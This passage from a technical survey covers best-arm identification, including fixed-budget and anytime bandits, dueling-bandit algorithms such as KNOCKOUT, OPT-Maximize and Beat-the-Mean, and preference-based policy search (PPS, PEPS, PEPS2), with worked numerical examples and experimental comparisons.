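The parameter a controls how much the learner explores. With a set to about 0.7·(N − K)/H, the error is at most 2NK·exp(−(N − K)/(18H)), but this setting requires H. If the learner overestimates H, it explores too little, and a best arm with an unlucky start may never be drawn enough to correct its average. If it underestimates H, it draws weak arms too often and measures the leading arms poorly. Audibert and colleagues could not prove that using a running estimate of H preserves the error rate, and they doubt that it does in general. In their simulations, a version with such an estimate still beat Successive Rejects, which has a proven guarantee, every time, including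 on a set-up they had designed to make it fail.

### One run, every accuracy

A fixed-budget learner has a strength that partly makes up for this. A PAC guarantee covers only the ε that the user chose. Sequential Halving takes no ε at all, yet *Revisiting Simple Regret* proves a bound for every ε simultaneously:

P(returned arm is more than ε worse than the best) ≤ exp(−N/(c·H₂(ε)))

Here c again hides logarithmic factors, and N has to exceed a minimum that depends on the gaps of the bad arms. The hardness now varies with ε:

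H₂(ε) = (1/g(ε/2)) · max j/Δ², taken over the arms that are more than ε worse than the best,

where g(x) counts the arms within x of the best, including the best itself. Near-ties drop out of the maximum, since returning one of them does no harm. The division by g(ε/2) reflects that the learner fails only if it loses all the good arms, and that becomes less likely the more of them there are.

Suppose four arms have means of 0.6, 0.58, 0.4 and 0.3. At ε = 0.01 the hardness is 5,000, because the learner has to tell the top two arms apart. At ε = 0.05 either of those arms will do, and the hardness falls to 37.5. The same run, with no ε chosen in advance, may therefore have little chance of finding the best arm but an excellent chance of finding one within 0.05 of it.

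The effect is greatest when there are many arms. *Revisiting Simple Regret* studies instances where the gap of the arm ranked j is (j/K)^α, and fits this pattern to the leading entries in a *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest. For α above 1/2, H₂(ε) is less than 4/ε² however many arms there are, because the number of good arms grows as fast as the number of bad ones. The dependence on good arms is close to the best possible, since the bound nearly matches Katz-Samuels and Jamieson's 2020 lower bound when g(ε) and g(ε/2) are of similar size.

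H₂(ε) still contains unknown gaps, so these bounds are not certificates either. But if the learner gives up the benefit of easy instances, it can state a guarantee with no unknowns in it. For an even split with rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(returned arm is more than ε worse than the best) ≤ (K − 1)·exp(−Nε²/K)

on every instance. With eight arms and 2,400 draws, the learner can promise 95 percent confidence that its answer is within about 0.13 of the best.

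Sequential Halving has a worst-case bound of the same kind. Hwang and Park (2026) show in *Box Thirding* that the usual schedule, which doubles the draws per arm in each round, weakens the exponent in this bound by a factor of log₂K. Any growth factor strictly between 1 and 2 removes this loss, because more of the budget then goes to the first round, where the most arms are compared on the fewest draws each. Their bound is smallest with a factor of about 1.73. In the example with eight arms, this factor would change the draws per arm from 10, 20 and 40 to roughly 11, 20 and 34.

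### When nobody knows the budget

Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving both need to know the budget N at the start to set their schedules. N is often unknown then, because volunteers leave or the money lasts longer than planned. An *anytime algorithm* can give an answer at any moment, with a guarantee for that moment. Balagopalan and colleagues define this guarantee for a time that is fixed in advance but unknown to the learner, so it doesn't cover someone who stops when the results look convincing.

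The standard construction restarts the algorithm with doubled budgets. The learner runs Sequential Halving with 240 draws, then starts over with 480, then with 960, and its current answer is the one from the last completed run. The worst time to stop is just before a run finishes. At draw 1,679, one short of the end of the third run, the current answer is based on only 480 draws. The last completed run always has more than a quarter of all the draws so far, so doubling increases the budget needed by at most a factor of about four. *Revisiting Simple Regret* proves that this version, Doubling Sequential Halving, keeps the guarantee for every ε.

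Doubling fails if the budget is too small to draw every arm once. With 5,000 captions and 3,000 ratings, the learner has to ignore some captions. Bracketed Sequential Halving, from the same paper, starts with a small random subset of the arms, called a bracket, and adds larger brackets as it makes more draws. It runs the doubling method within each bracket and then compares the brackets' winners. It needs no N, ε or δ, but it shares little information between brackets. Hwang and Park calculate that after N draws only about N/(log₂N)² arms have had a real chance of being returned.

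Their own method, Box Thirding, avoids restarts by keeping arms in boxes of three, arranged in levels. When a box is full, the method moves the arm with the highest average up a level and gives it extra draws, discards the lowest, and keeps the middle one, without new draws, for a later comparison at the same level. A third of the arms move up at once, a third of those kept back move up after their next comparison, and so on. These fractions, 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …, add up to one half, so each level halves the field as Sequential Halving does, but without knowing N. The learner always recommends the best arm in the highest occupied box. After six draws, for example, it has drawn three arms once, given the best of them two more draws, and drawn a fourth arm once. If the budget ends there, it returns the arm with three draws.

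Hwang and Park distinguish two risks. The learner may never seriously consider a good arm, or it may consider one and misjudge it. Box Thirding reduces the first risk because the number of arms it seriously considers grows in proportion to N. They bound the second risk by an expression of the form exp(−c·Nε²/K), where c is a constant. When N is no larger than K and values lie between 0 and 1, the size of the exponent is at most a constant, so the bound doesn't guarantee a small error. Support for using the method with so few draws therefore comes from experiments.

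Those are encouraging. Hwang and Park simulated ratings for 5,513 captions from another *New Yorker* contest, with 10,000 draws and 1,000 repetitions. Without noise, one look at each caption is enough and an even split had the lowest simple regret, with Box Thirding close behind. As they added noise, the even split deteriorated quickly while Box Thirding stayed strong. They also ran a test with 128 arms and 896 draws, which is seven per arm:

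| Method | Knows the budget? | Average simple regret |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Halving, growth factor 1.7 | Yes | 0.045 |
| Box Thirding | No | 0.049 |
| Sequential Halving, growth factor 2 | Yes | 0.052 |
| UCB-E | Yes | 0.066 |
| Bracketed Sequential Halving | No | 0.099 |

Not knowing the budget thus hurt Box Thirding very little here. It hurt more with 1,024 arms and 10,240 draws, where Box Thirding's regret was 0.027, against 0.020 for the best method that knew N. In all these tests, each draw was a numerical score for a single arm. A learner that collects duels could use Box Thirding by giving it wins against random opponents as scores, but it would then be looking for the Borda winner, and those results are noisier than most of the simulated ratings.

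## Why must some comparison algorithms be told their accuracy before they start?

Some dueling-bandit algorithms must be given an accuracy ε, rather than the budget that Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving require. They compare two arms, permanently drop one and move on, using ε to set how long to compare each pair. Xu and colleagues name KNOCKOUT and OPT-Maximize as examples and contrast them with Beat-the-Mean, which can start without ε and becomes more accurate the longer it runs. Their policy learner can use either kind, but the number of comparisons it will get in a given state often isn't known in advance.

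In all three algorithms, ε is a shortfall in win probability. At ε = 0.1, the best arm may win up to 60 percent of its comparisons with the returned arm.

### Two assumptions about preferences

If the win probabilities can be anything at all, finding the best arm takes on the order of K² comparisons. The three algorithms need only about K, apart from logarithmic factors, because they assume that the results for some pairs limit the results for others. Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier (2014), in *A Survey of Preference-based Online Learning with Bandit Algorithms*, set out the usual assumptions. The arms have a true order, and the better of any two wins more than half of their comparisons. For arms i, j and k in that order, with Δ(i, j) for the gap between i and j, two further conditions apply:

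- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: Δ(i, k) ≥ max(Δ(i, j), Δ(j, k))
- *Stochastic triangle inequality*: Δ(i, k) ≤ Δ(i, j) + Δ(j, k)

Suppose 55 percent of people prefer A to B and 60 percent prefer B to C. Strong transitivity then requires at least 60 percent to prefer A to C, and the triangle inequality allows at most 65 percent. Under strong transitivity, the Condorcet winner is also the Borda winner, because the best arm does at least as well as any other arm against every opponent.

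Real preferences can break both conditions. Yue and Joachims (2011), in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, give estimates for six ranking methods in a search engine for scientific papers. Method A led B by 0.05 and B led D by 0.06, but A led D by only 0.04. They therefore relax strong transitivity with a factor γ ≥ 1. For every pair j, k with j ahead of k, γ times the best arm's lead over k must be at least the larger of the best arm's lead over j and j's lead over k. Their data meet this condition with γ = 1.5. They also say the data satisfy the triangle inequality, but the printed figures violate it, since A led C by 0.05 and C led E by 0.01, yet A led E by 0.11. These are all estimates, so some of the violations may be noise.

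### KNOCKOUT

Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, build KNOCKOUT on the kind of tournament described earlier, with random pairings and a share δ/2ⁱ of the failure probability for round i. KNOCKOUT also gives each round a share of the accuracy:

εᵢ = c·ε / 2^(i/3), with c = 2^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.26

The cap on the number of comparisons in a match follows from these two shares:

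mᵢ = ln(2/δᵢ) / (2εᵢ²), with δᵢ = δ/2ⁱ

If neither arm has won the match when it reaches its cap, the arm with more wins advances. Without ε, the learner has no cap for its first match, which could continue indefinitely if the two arms are equally good.

The table shows the caps for 16 arms, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Round | Matches | Share of ε | Cap per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.021 | 5,148 |
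| 2 | 4 | 0.016 | 9,465 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.013 | 17,076 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.010 | 30,364 |

The whole tournament can take about 143,600 comparisons. Later matches last longer, but there are fewer of them, so the total grows only in proportion to K.

The guarantee depends on the triangle inequality. In round 1 the best arm may lose to an arm that is up to 0.021 worse. That arm may then lose to one that is 0.016 worse still, and so on. The inequality limits the final winner's shortfall against the best arm to the sum of these gaps, which is never more than ε. Falahatgar and colleagues prove that on the order of γ²K/ε² · log(1/δ) comparisons suffice, which is the best possible up to a constant factor when γ = 1.

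A match can end well before its cap. The learner stops as soon as the leader's confidence interval lies entirely above 1/2 − εᵢ, which shows that the leader is at most εᵢ worse than its opponent. In round 1 of the example, a match takes about 35 comparisons if one arm wins 90 percent of them, takes about 600 if it wins 60 percent, and runs to the cap if the arms are equal.

ε therefore serves mainly to limit the time spent on near-ties. In one simulation, the best of 15 arms beat each of the others 60 percent of the time, while the gaps among the other 14 shrank from 0.01 to 0.001. KNOCKOUT needed the same number of comparisons throughout. A rival algorithm that takes no ε and looks for the exact winner needed far more comparisons as the gaps shrank, as TREEASCENT did.

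### OPT-Maximize

OPT-Maximize comes from a second paper of the same year, by Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues, *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions*, and does without the triangle inequality. Its main component, SEQ-ELIMINATE, keeps one arm as champion and tests the others against it one at a time. In each test the learner makes

(2/ε²) · ln(2K/δ)

comparisons. If the challenger's observed lead is at least ε/2, it becomes the champion. Otherwise the learner drops it. The test reliably distinguishes a challenger that is no better than the champion from one that is at least ε better. For a lead between 0 and ε, either decision is acceptable.

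To see why strong transitivity is enough, suppose every test avoids the errors it is designed to prevent. Then the champion never gets worse, and if the best arm becomes champion, it remains champion. If the best arm fails as a challenger, the champion at that moment is less than ε worse than the best arm, and by strong transitivity any better champion that follows is also within ε of the best. This loss occurs only once, so the learner doesn't have to divide ε among rounds.

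For the same 16 arms, each test takes 1,292 comparisons and all 15 take about 19,400, against KNOCKOUT's maximum of 143,600. SEQ-ELIMINATE has an extra factor of log K in its bound, however, which matters when there are many arms and δ is not very small. If δ is above 1/K, OPT-Maximize first reduces the field:

1. Run SEQ-ELIMINATE at accuracy ε/3 on a random sample of arms. The winner becomes the anchor.
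2. Test every arm against the anchor and drop those that don't appear clearly better, where the test separates leads of ε/3 from leads of 2ε/3. Repeat until only on the order of √(K log K) arms remain.
3. Test the remaining arms against the anchor once more, now separating leads of 2ε/3 from leads of ε. If none passes, return the anchor. If one does, run SEQ-ELIMINATE on the remaining arms.

Every step uses ε to set the number of comparisons and the decision threshold. The full method needs on the order of K/ε² · log(1/δ) comparisons. In simulations at δ = 0.1, though, SEQ-ELIMINATE without the reduction used fewer comparisons up to about 1,300 arms. The formula for SEQ-ELIMINATE's number of comparisons is also conservative. With 100 arms and ε = 0.09, it gives about 185,800, but the version that Falahatgar and colleagues ran averaged 56,683 and found the best arm in all 100 runs.

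They also tested KNOCKOUT when the triangle inequality fails. The best of ten arms had a tiny lead over four rivals and beat the other five every time, and all other pairs were nearly even. The best arm can then lose a near-even match to one of its four rivals, which can lose another to one of the five weak arms. Each loss looks negligible, but KNOCKOUT can end up returning an arm that always loses to the best one. With a permitted failure probability of 0.1, KNOCKOUT failed in 12 percent of runs when the small gaps were 0.001 and in 26 percent when they were 0.0001. Over 100 runs, 12 percent is compatible with the guarantee and 26 percent is not. SEQ-ELIMINATE returned an acceptable arm in every run at the smaller gap.

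### Beat-the-Mean

Beat-the-Mean doesn't settle one pair at a time. It keeps a pool of arms and measures all of them to about the same precision:

1. Pick the arm with the fewest recorded comparisons and compare it with a random member of the pool. Record the result for the picked arm only.
2. Score each arm by the fraction of its recorded comparisons that it won.
3. If the interval around the lowest score lies below the interval around the highest, remove the lowest arm. Delete all comparisons with that arm from the other arms' records.
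4. Stop when one arm remains or the comparisons run out, and return the arm with the highest score.

The score estimates an arm's chance of beating a random member of the current pool, which Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier call the "mean" arm. The deletions in step 3 keep that estimate unbiased when the pool changes. Since the learner always picks the arm with the fewest comparisons, it has a usable score for every arm in the pool shortly after the start. If it stops early, it can still identify the arm with the highest score, but the confidence intervals are wider.

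The version with a PAC guarantee does list ε among its inputs, which seems to contradict Xu and colleagues. But it uses ε only to calculate n, the number of recorded comparisons per arm at which it stops:

n = (36γ⁶/ε²) · ln(K³n/δ), rounded up

The user can also choose n and solve for ε. The algorithm then doesn't need to be given an accuracy at the start, but it still needs δ, γ and a value of n to set the width of its intervals. That width depends on n only through a logarithm, so with 16 arms and n around 80,000, overstating n tenfold widens the intervals by about 5 percent. An error in ε affects KNOCKOUT much more, because its caps grow with 1/ε².

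Yue and Joachims prove that their method meets the (ε, δ) guarantee under relaxed transitivity and the triangle inequality, which need to hold only for triples that include the best arm. The table compares the algorithms for K = 16, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 1. The bounds omit constants, but the last column includes them.

| Algorithm | Transitivity | Triangle inequality | Bound | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
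| KNOCKOUT | Strong, or relaxed with known γ | Yes | γ²K/ε² · log(1/δ) | At most 143,600 |
| OPT-Maximize | Strong | No | K/ε² · log(1/δ) | 19,400 |
| Beat-the-Mean | Relaxed, with known γ | Yes | γ⁶K/ε² · log(Kn/δ) | 1.3 million if no arm leaves |

Beat-the-Mean's flexibility greatly weakens its proven guarantees. At γ = 1.5, the factor γ⁶ multiplies the number of comparisons required by the proof by another factor of about 11. With only 3,000 comparisons, each of the 16 arms gets about 187, and the proven intervals are so wide that the learner can't remove any arm. It therefore does the same as an even split, which at this budget guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, a Borda score within about 0.17 of the highest. The guarantee in terms of ε is uninformative at this budget, since the formula gives a value above 1 and no shortfall can exceed 0.5.

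### When the preset accuracy is wrong

Setting ε too large can make the learner return a worse arm than its data support. In the example with 16 arms and ε = 0.1, suppose the best arm challenges a champion and has a true lead of 0.04 over it. After 1,292 comparisons, the best arm will almost certainly have more wins, but SEQ-ELIMINATE requires an observed lead of 0.05, so it drops the best arm about 76 percent of the time. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the champion is within 0.1 of the best. The learner also stops after about 19,400 comparisons even if the budget allowed 80,000, which would have been enough for an accuracy of about 0.05.

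A smaller ε avoids this but requires many more comparisons. Halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 quadruples the number, to about 77,500 for SEQ-ELIMINATE and at most 574,000 for KNOCKOUT. Most of KNOCKOUT's increase comes from near-ties. A first-round match in which one arm wins 90 percent of the time grows from about 35 comparisons to 37, while the cap for two equal arms rises from 5,148 to about 20,600. If the best arm is far ahead of all the others, these extra comparisons only help decide which of the other arms is eliminated first.

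If the comparison budget runs out before the algorithm finishes, its guarantee no longer applies. With 3,000 comparisons and ε = 0.1, KNOCKOUT may not even complete its first match. SEQ-ELIMINATE completes two of its 15 tests, which cover three arms, and the learner has no information about the other 13. Since SEQ-ELIMINATE takes the arms in random order, the chance that the best arm is among those 13 is 81 percent. The same problem arises with a larger budget that is still too small. After 100,000 comparisons, KNOCKOUT may be in the middle of its third round, with several remaining arms that have never been compared with one another. The learner can pick one of them, but the proof doesn't cover that choice.

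### Turning a budget into an accuracy

The user can avoid an unfinished run by calculating ε from the budget. If the worst-case cost is K·ln(1/δ)/ε², setting it equal to N and solving gives

ε = √( K·ln(1/δ) / N )

For K = 16, δ = 0.05 and N = 3,000 comparisons, ε is about 0.13 if we ignore the constant in the bound, but the constant is large enough to matter. At ε = 0.13, SEQ-ELIMINATE needs about 11,500 comparisons, so it would complete only three of its 15 tests within the budget. KNOCKOUT could need 85,000.

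The calculation has to start from the actual number of comparisons. For SEQ-ELIMINATE this gives

ε = √( 2(K − 1)·ln(2K/δ) / N ),

which is about 0.25 in the example. Each test then gets 200 comparisons, and the run ends on budget with its guarantee intact. The guarantee is weak, however, since the best arm may beat the returned one up to 75 percent of the time. KNOCKOUT's caps give an ε of 0.69, which guarantees nothing.

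Even with the right constants, the formula contains only K, δ and N, so it gives the same ε for easy and hard instances. Suppose the best arm beats one close rival 55 percent of the time, and both of them beat the other 14 arms 90 percent of the time. SEQ-ELIMINATE still spends 200 comparisons on every test. If the close rival is champion when the best arm challenges it, the best arm needs an observed lead of about 0.13 and gets it only about once in 70 runs. A learner that settled the 14 easy contests in 50 comparisons each would have 2,300 left for the two top arms, and a simple majority would almost certainly pick the better one. To save comparisons this way, the learner has to find out during the run which contests are easy.

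## How is an accuracy target or a budget divided among states?

So far the learner has chosen one arm from a fixed set. A robot that carries a cup across a table makes many choices in a row, and the best move depends on where the cup is. Xu and colleagues treat such a task as a collection of dueling bandits, one for each state. The learner then has to divide its accuracy target, failure probability or budget among the states.

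### Hidden rewards, visible trajectories

An episode lasts H steps. At each step the learner is in one of S states and picks one of A actions. The action earns a reward, and chance determines the next state. Xu and colleagues assume that each state can occur at only one step, so 20 states over 5 steps could mean four possible states at each step. The *value* of a policy from a given state is the average total reward it earns from there to the end of the episode, on a scale from 0 to 1.

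The learner sees the *trajectory*, which is the sequence of states and actions in an episode, but never the rewards. It can ask a person to choose the better of two trajectories, or of two partial trajectories that start at the same step. Most reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of each action, but the learner can't recover that value from comparisons, since adding the same constant to every reward leaves all preferences unchanged. It can still learn which of two actions is better, which is enough to build a policy.

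The assumption that Xu and colleagues make about preferences, described earlier, has a constant C₀ > 0. Whenever policy π₁ has a higher value than π₂ from state s,

P(a run of π₁ from s beats a run of π₂ from s) − 1/2 ≥ C₀ · (v₁ − v₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the two values. A learner that limits the shortfall in win probability to x thereby limits the loss of value to x/C₀. The constant can't exceed 1/2 if some pair of policies differs by the full range of values, because no win probability exceeds 1.

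They prove that the assumption holds when the win probability rises linearly with the difference in reward between the trajectories. They also prove that it holds when actions have deterministic effects and the better trajectory always wins with the same probability above one half. The assumption can fail when chance affects the next state and the judge makes few mistakes, as in the earlier example of a policy that earns 1 in one run out of ten.

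### PPS: one dueling bandit per state

Suppose a simulator can start an episode in any state. *Preference-based Policy Search* (PPS) then works backwards from the last step:

1. In every state of the last step, run a dueling bandit with the A actions as its arms, and record the winning action.
2. Move back one step. To compare two actions in a state, try each one from that state and follow the recorded actions to the end of the episode.
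3. Ask which of the two trajectories is better, and give the answer to that state's dueling bandit.
4. Record the winner in every state of this step, then repeat from step 2 until the first step is done.

An arm is therefore an action together with the policy the learner has already found for the later steps. That policy may be slightly wrong, so errors could build up as the learner works backward through the steps. Xu and colleagues limit these errors with the *performance difference lemma*, a standard result on how the values of two policies differ.

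To see how it works, take a policy that follows the optimal policy for the first h steps and the learned policy afterwards, and let V(h) be its value. V(0) is then the value of the learned policy and V(H) the best possible value. The total loss splits into H parts:

V(H) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(H) − V(H − 1)]

The two policies in each bracket differ only in their action at step h. If the dueling bandits ensure that the learned action is at most ε/H worse than the best action when the same policy is followed afterward, it is also at most ε/H worse than the optimal policy's action. Each bracket averages this difference over the states that the optimal policy reaches at step h, so each is at most ε/H, and the H brackets add up to at most ε.

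The learner divides ε by H, not by S, because an episode passes through only one state per step. It divides δ by S because a failure in any state could spoil the policy. Dividing ε increases the number of comparisons much more than dividing δ does. With H = 5, dividing ε multiplies the comparisons in each state by 25, since their number grows with 1/ε². With S = 20 and δ = 0.05, dividing δ only doubles the logarithm ln(1/δ), from ln(20) to ln(400).

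With OPT-Maximize as the dueling bandit, which requires strong transitivity, PPS needs on the order of

H²SA/ε² · log(S/δ)

comparisons. For H = 5, S = 20, A = 3 and ε = 0.1, the fraction is 150,000. The actual number is much larger. If C₀ is 1/2, each dueling bandit must find an action with a shortfall in win probability of at most 0.01. OPT-Maximize then makes about 155,700 comparisons for each of two tests in every state, which adds up to about 6.2 million.

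The lemma allows steps to have unequal shares of ε. Suppose there are two steps, one with a single state and the other with eight. Equal shares require 36 units of A/ε², while giving one third of ε to the single-state step and two thirds to the other requires 27. The larger step should get a looser target because its target applies to more states.

### PEPS: reaching the state first

Without a simulator, the learner has to reach a state before it can compare actions there. *Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search* (PEPS) also works backwards through the states, but first learns how to reach each one:

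1. Choose a target state, and set an artificial reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 for everything else.
2. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on this reward for up to N₀ episodes. Xu and colleagues use one called EULER.
3. Whenever an episode reaches the target, take an action that the dueling bandit wants to test, then follow the actions already recorded for later steps.
4. After two such arrivals, ask a person to compare the two trajectories from the target onwards.

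Nobody has to judge anything for the artificial reward, so exploration takes episodes but no comparisons.

Some states are hard to reach under any policy. Let μ(s) be the highest probability with which any policy reaches state s. PEPS can neglect states where μ(s) is below ε/(2S), which is 0.0025 in the example. The optimal policy reaches each of them with at most that probability, and a mistake there causes a loss of at most 1, so their combined expected loss is at most ε/2. The remaining ε/2 covers errors in the other states. For those, Xu and colleagues prove that at least about μ(s)·N₀/2 of the episodes reach the target state.

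PEPS can divide this remainder in two ways. With a preset accuracy, every dueling bandit gets the same target of order ε/H and stops when it meets it. This works with any algorithm in the previous section, including OPT-Maximize. Without a target, the dueling bandit uses all N₀ episodes and becomes as accurate as they allow, so it has to be an algorithm such as Beat-the-Mean, which also requires the triangle inequality. The table gives the bounds for both versions, without constants and logarithms.

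| Quantity | Preset accuracy | No target |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | H²SA/ε² = 150,000 | HS²A/ε² = 600,000 |
| Steps, for collecting comparisons | H³S²A/ε³ = 150 million | H²S²A/ε² = 3 million |
| Steps, for learning to reach states | S⁴AH³/ε = 600 million | S⁴AH³/ε = 600 million |

The version without a target makes better use of its steps because it accepts less accuracy in states that are hard to reach. Its loss of value in state s is at most about

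ε(s) = ε / (2√(μ(s)·S·H)),

which is 0.005 for a state that some policy always reaches, 0.01 at μ(s) = 0.25 and 0.05 at μ(s) = 0.01. The equal share ε/(2H) would be 0.01 everywhere. A rarely visited state contributes little to the total loss, so a larger error there is harmless. Weighting each ε(s) by how often the optimal policy visits the state, which is at most μ(s), and adding up the results gives at most ε/2 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

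The learner makes the extra comparisons in states that are easy to reach, where it continues after reaching the accuracy it needs. The figure of 600,000 covers the case where every state can be reached in nearly every episode. If no policy could reach any state more than a quarter of the time, both versions would have an accuracy target of 0.01 and need roughly the same number of comparisons.

The saving in steps also matters less than it appears to from the second row, because both versions need the 600 million steps in the third row, for totals of 750 million and 603 million. Including the logarithms makes the shared term larger, and the difference almost disappears at ε = 0.1. Xu and colleagues note that comparisons are often more expensive than exploration. If so, the preset accuracy is the better choice on these bounds for a problem of this size.

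Its bound on the number of comparisons, and so on human effort, is the same as for PPS despite the lack of a simulator. The best lower bound that Xu and colleagues cite is smaller by a factor of H², at order SA/ε², or 6,000 in the example. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, object that the algorithm's sample complexity is not provably optimal and that its dueling-bandit component restricts the preferences it can handle. They study cumulative regret instead, assuming that a trajectory's score is a linear function of known features.

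### PEPS2: measuring the states before setting the targets

Xu and colleagues propose PEPS2, which uses OPT-Maximize without giving every state the same target. Its first phase estimates how reachable each state is. The learner uses the artificial reward to find a policy that reaches the state, runs that policy N₁ times, and counts the arrivals. It then doubles the observed frequency and adds a margin, so that the estimate is unlikely to be below μ(s).

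In the second phase, each state gets its own preset accuracy:

ε(s) = ε / (4√(μ̂(s)·S·H)),

where μ̂(s) is the estimate. In the example this is 0.0025 for a state with an estimate of 1, and 0.0125 for a state with an estimate of 0.04. Any dueling-bandit algorithm that takes an accuracy can then run in each state.

PEPS2 has the same bound on comparisons as PEPS without a target, apart from slightly better logarithmic factors, but it uses extra episodes to measure the states. The summary bound for PEPS2 with OPT-Maximize leaves out the N₁ test runs, which add on the order of HS³/ε² steps. In the example, the test runs take 4 million steps and collecting comparisons takes 3 million, both small next to the 600 million steps for learning to reach the states.

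### The fixed-budget version

For a budget of N episodes, Xu and colleagues aim N/S episodes at each non-terminating state, where S now counts only the non-terminating states. They start a dueling bandit in every state at the outset. If an episode aimed at one state lands in another state of the same step, the learner uses it to test an action there. Each state is therefore the target of the same number of episodes, but the number of comparisons collected varies between states.

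Xu and colleagues use Beat-the-Mean as the dueling bandit, as in the version of PEPS without a target. In their experiments they also replace EULER with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that takes less computation.

They describe the adaptation as easy but prove no theorem for it. The proofs for PEPS require N₀ to be large enough for a given ε, and N/S may be far too small for any useful ε. N also counts episodes, and each comparison uses two. With 1,000 episodes and 20 states, each state is the target for 50 episodes. If all 50 reach that state and no other episodes do, they allow at most 25 comparisons there.

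Suppose each state has two actions and the better one wins 60 percent of comparisons. A majority of 25 comparisons picks the better action about 85 percent of the time. If an episode passes through five such states, with 25 comparisons for each, the chance that all five choices are right is about 43 percent. A wrong choice may do little harm, but the example shows how quickly a budget becomes inadequate when it has to cover many decisions.

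The printed pseudocode also contains an apparent error. It stores trajectories for all states in one buffer and compares them when the buffer holds two, so the learner can pair a trajectory from one state with a trajectory from another and treat the result as a comparison between two actions in the second state. The pseudocode also doesn't empty the buffer after a comparison, so it produces only one comparison for each target. The experiments presumably used a working version, which needs a separate buffer for each state and has to empty it after each comparison.

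### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues tested the fixed-budget version in two simulated environments. The first is a grid world, where the learner moves right or down from the upper left corner of a 4 × 4 grid to the lower right. Three randomly chosen cells each carry a reward of 1/3, and the highest possible total is 2/3. The second is a random decision problem with 20 states, five steps and random transitions between states.

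A simulated judge preferred the trajectory with the higher reward with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−d/c)),

where d is the difference in total reward. At c = 0.001 the judge is almost always right, and at c = 1 it is often wrong. The budgets ranged from two to eight episodes per non-terminating state, and each experiment had 32 repeats.

For comparison, they ran two older algorithms. DPS (Double Posterior Sampling) estimates rewards and transitions with Bayesian regression and acts on random draws from its estimates. EPMC (Every Visit Preference Monte Carlo) approximates each action's value from preferences.

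| Environment and judge | Result |
|---|---|
| Grid world, c = 0.001 | PEPS almost always found the exact optimal policy |
| Grid world, c = 1 | All three methods varied widely between runs |
| Grid world, very noisy linear preferences | PEPS did about as well as the others |
| Random problem, logistic judge | PEPS won by more than two standard deviations |
| Random problem, very noisy linear preferences | PEPS still did better than the others |

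PEPS also beat both methods in both environments when the judge made no errors. EPMC barely improved as the budget grew. Xu and colleagues suggest that DPS and EPMC explored almost at random because they need good value estimates to explore efficiently, whereas a dueling bandit forces the learner to try the actions.

These budgets are far smaller than the theory requires. The grid has 15 non-terminating cells, so the learner had 30 to 120 episodes, or at most 60 comparisons. In the random problem it had at most 160 episodes, or 80 comparisons, even if all 20 states count as non-terminating. The bound for PEPS without a target gives 600,000 comparisons at ε = 0.1 with three actions, which is 7,500 times the 80 available. With 80 comparisons, the same formula gives an ε of about 8.7, but no policy can lose more than 1 on the theory's scale.

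The results at c = 0.001 are good because two different totals in the grid world differ by at least 1/3. With a difference that large, the judge is practically never wrong, and one comparison of two paths shows which is better. At c = 1, the better path wins only 58 percent of the time when the totals differ by 1/3, and four comparisons, with ties broken at random, identify it about 62 percent of the time. With the linear preferences, which had a slope of 0.01, the better path wins only 50.3 percent of the time at the same difference, so no method could have learned much.

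The comparison also favours PEPS somewhat. DPS and EPMC are designed for low regret during learning rather than a good final policy, and they ran with default settings. For PEPS, Xu and colleagues searched over 108 combinations of learning rates, widths for two sets of confidence bounds and amounts of random exploration. Such a search isn't possible for someone who has to collect 80 comparisons from people. The experiments suggest that a dueling bandit in each state can work with very little data when judgements are reliable, but they don't test the guarantees.

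### What an even split costs

A simple example shows how much the learner could gain from an uneven split. Suppose two states belong to the same step, and the best policy reaches one of them in 90 percent of episodes and the other in 10 percent. Suppose also that n comparisons in a state leave an average error of 1/√n there. With 1,000 comparisons to divide, the total loss is

0.9/√n₁ + 0.1/√n₂, where n₁ + n₂ = 1,000.

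After n comparisons in a state that the policy reaches with probability p, one more comparison reduces the loss by about p/(2n^(3/2)). The best division makes this reduction the same in both states, so n must be proportional to p^(2/3).

| Comparisons | Loss in the common state | Loss in the rare state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 0.0402 | 0.0045 | 0.0447 |
| 900 and 100 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
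| 812 and 188 | 0.0316 | 0.0073 | 0.0389 |

The best division loses about 13 percent less than the even split. The even split does worse when there are more states and one of them gets nearly all the visits. With four states in a step, it can lose up to twice as much as the best division.

*Active Context Selection Improves Simple Regret in Contextual Bandits* (2026) derives the same power of 2/3 for a learner that seeks the best treatment for each of several subpopulations. It also considers a learner that can choose the subpopulation in only some rounds and takes whoever arrives in the rest. That learner should use its choices on groups that would otherwise get too few samples. In the example, 902 rounds without a choice would supply about 812 samples from the common group and 90 from the rare one. Choosing the rare group in the other 98 rounds would then give the best division.

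A learner that moves through states has less freedom. If no policy can change the 90-to-10 odds of reaching the two states, the learner's choice of target state has no effect. The fixed-budget version of PEPS uses every arrival, so it would collect about 900 comparisons in one state and 100 in the other, and its loss would be 3 percent above the minimum. If the learner could choose which state to reach, splitting episodes evenly would produce 500 comparisons in each, and its loss would be 15 percent above the minimum.

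The best division also depends on how often the best policy visits each state, which the learner doesn't know. PEPS learns what to do at the last step of an episode before it learns what to do at earlier steps. A learner can estimate how often some policy could reach a state, as PEPS2 does, but the best policy may avoid a state that is easy to reach.

The best division depends on how hard the choice in each state is, as well as how often the state is visited. For tasks with observed rewards, *Optimal Data Acquisition for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses how fast the error probability falls for a given division of samples among states and actions. A learner with a simulator can choose any division, but without one the division must be consistent with how episodes move between states.

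### BSAD: stopping when the choices are clear

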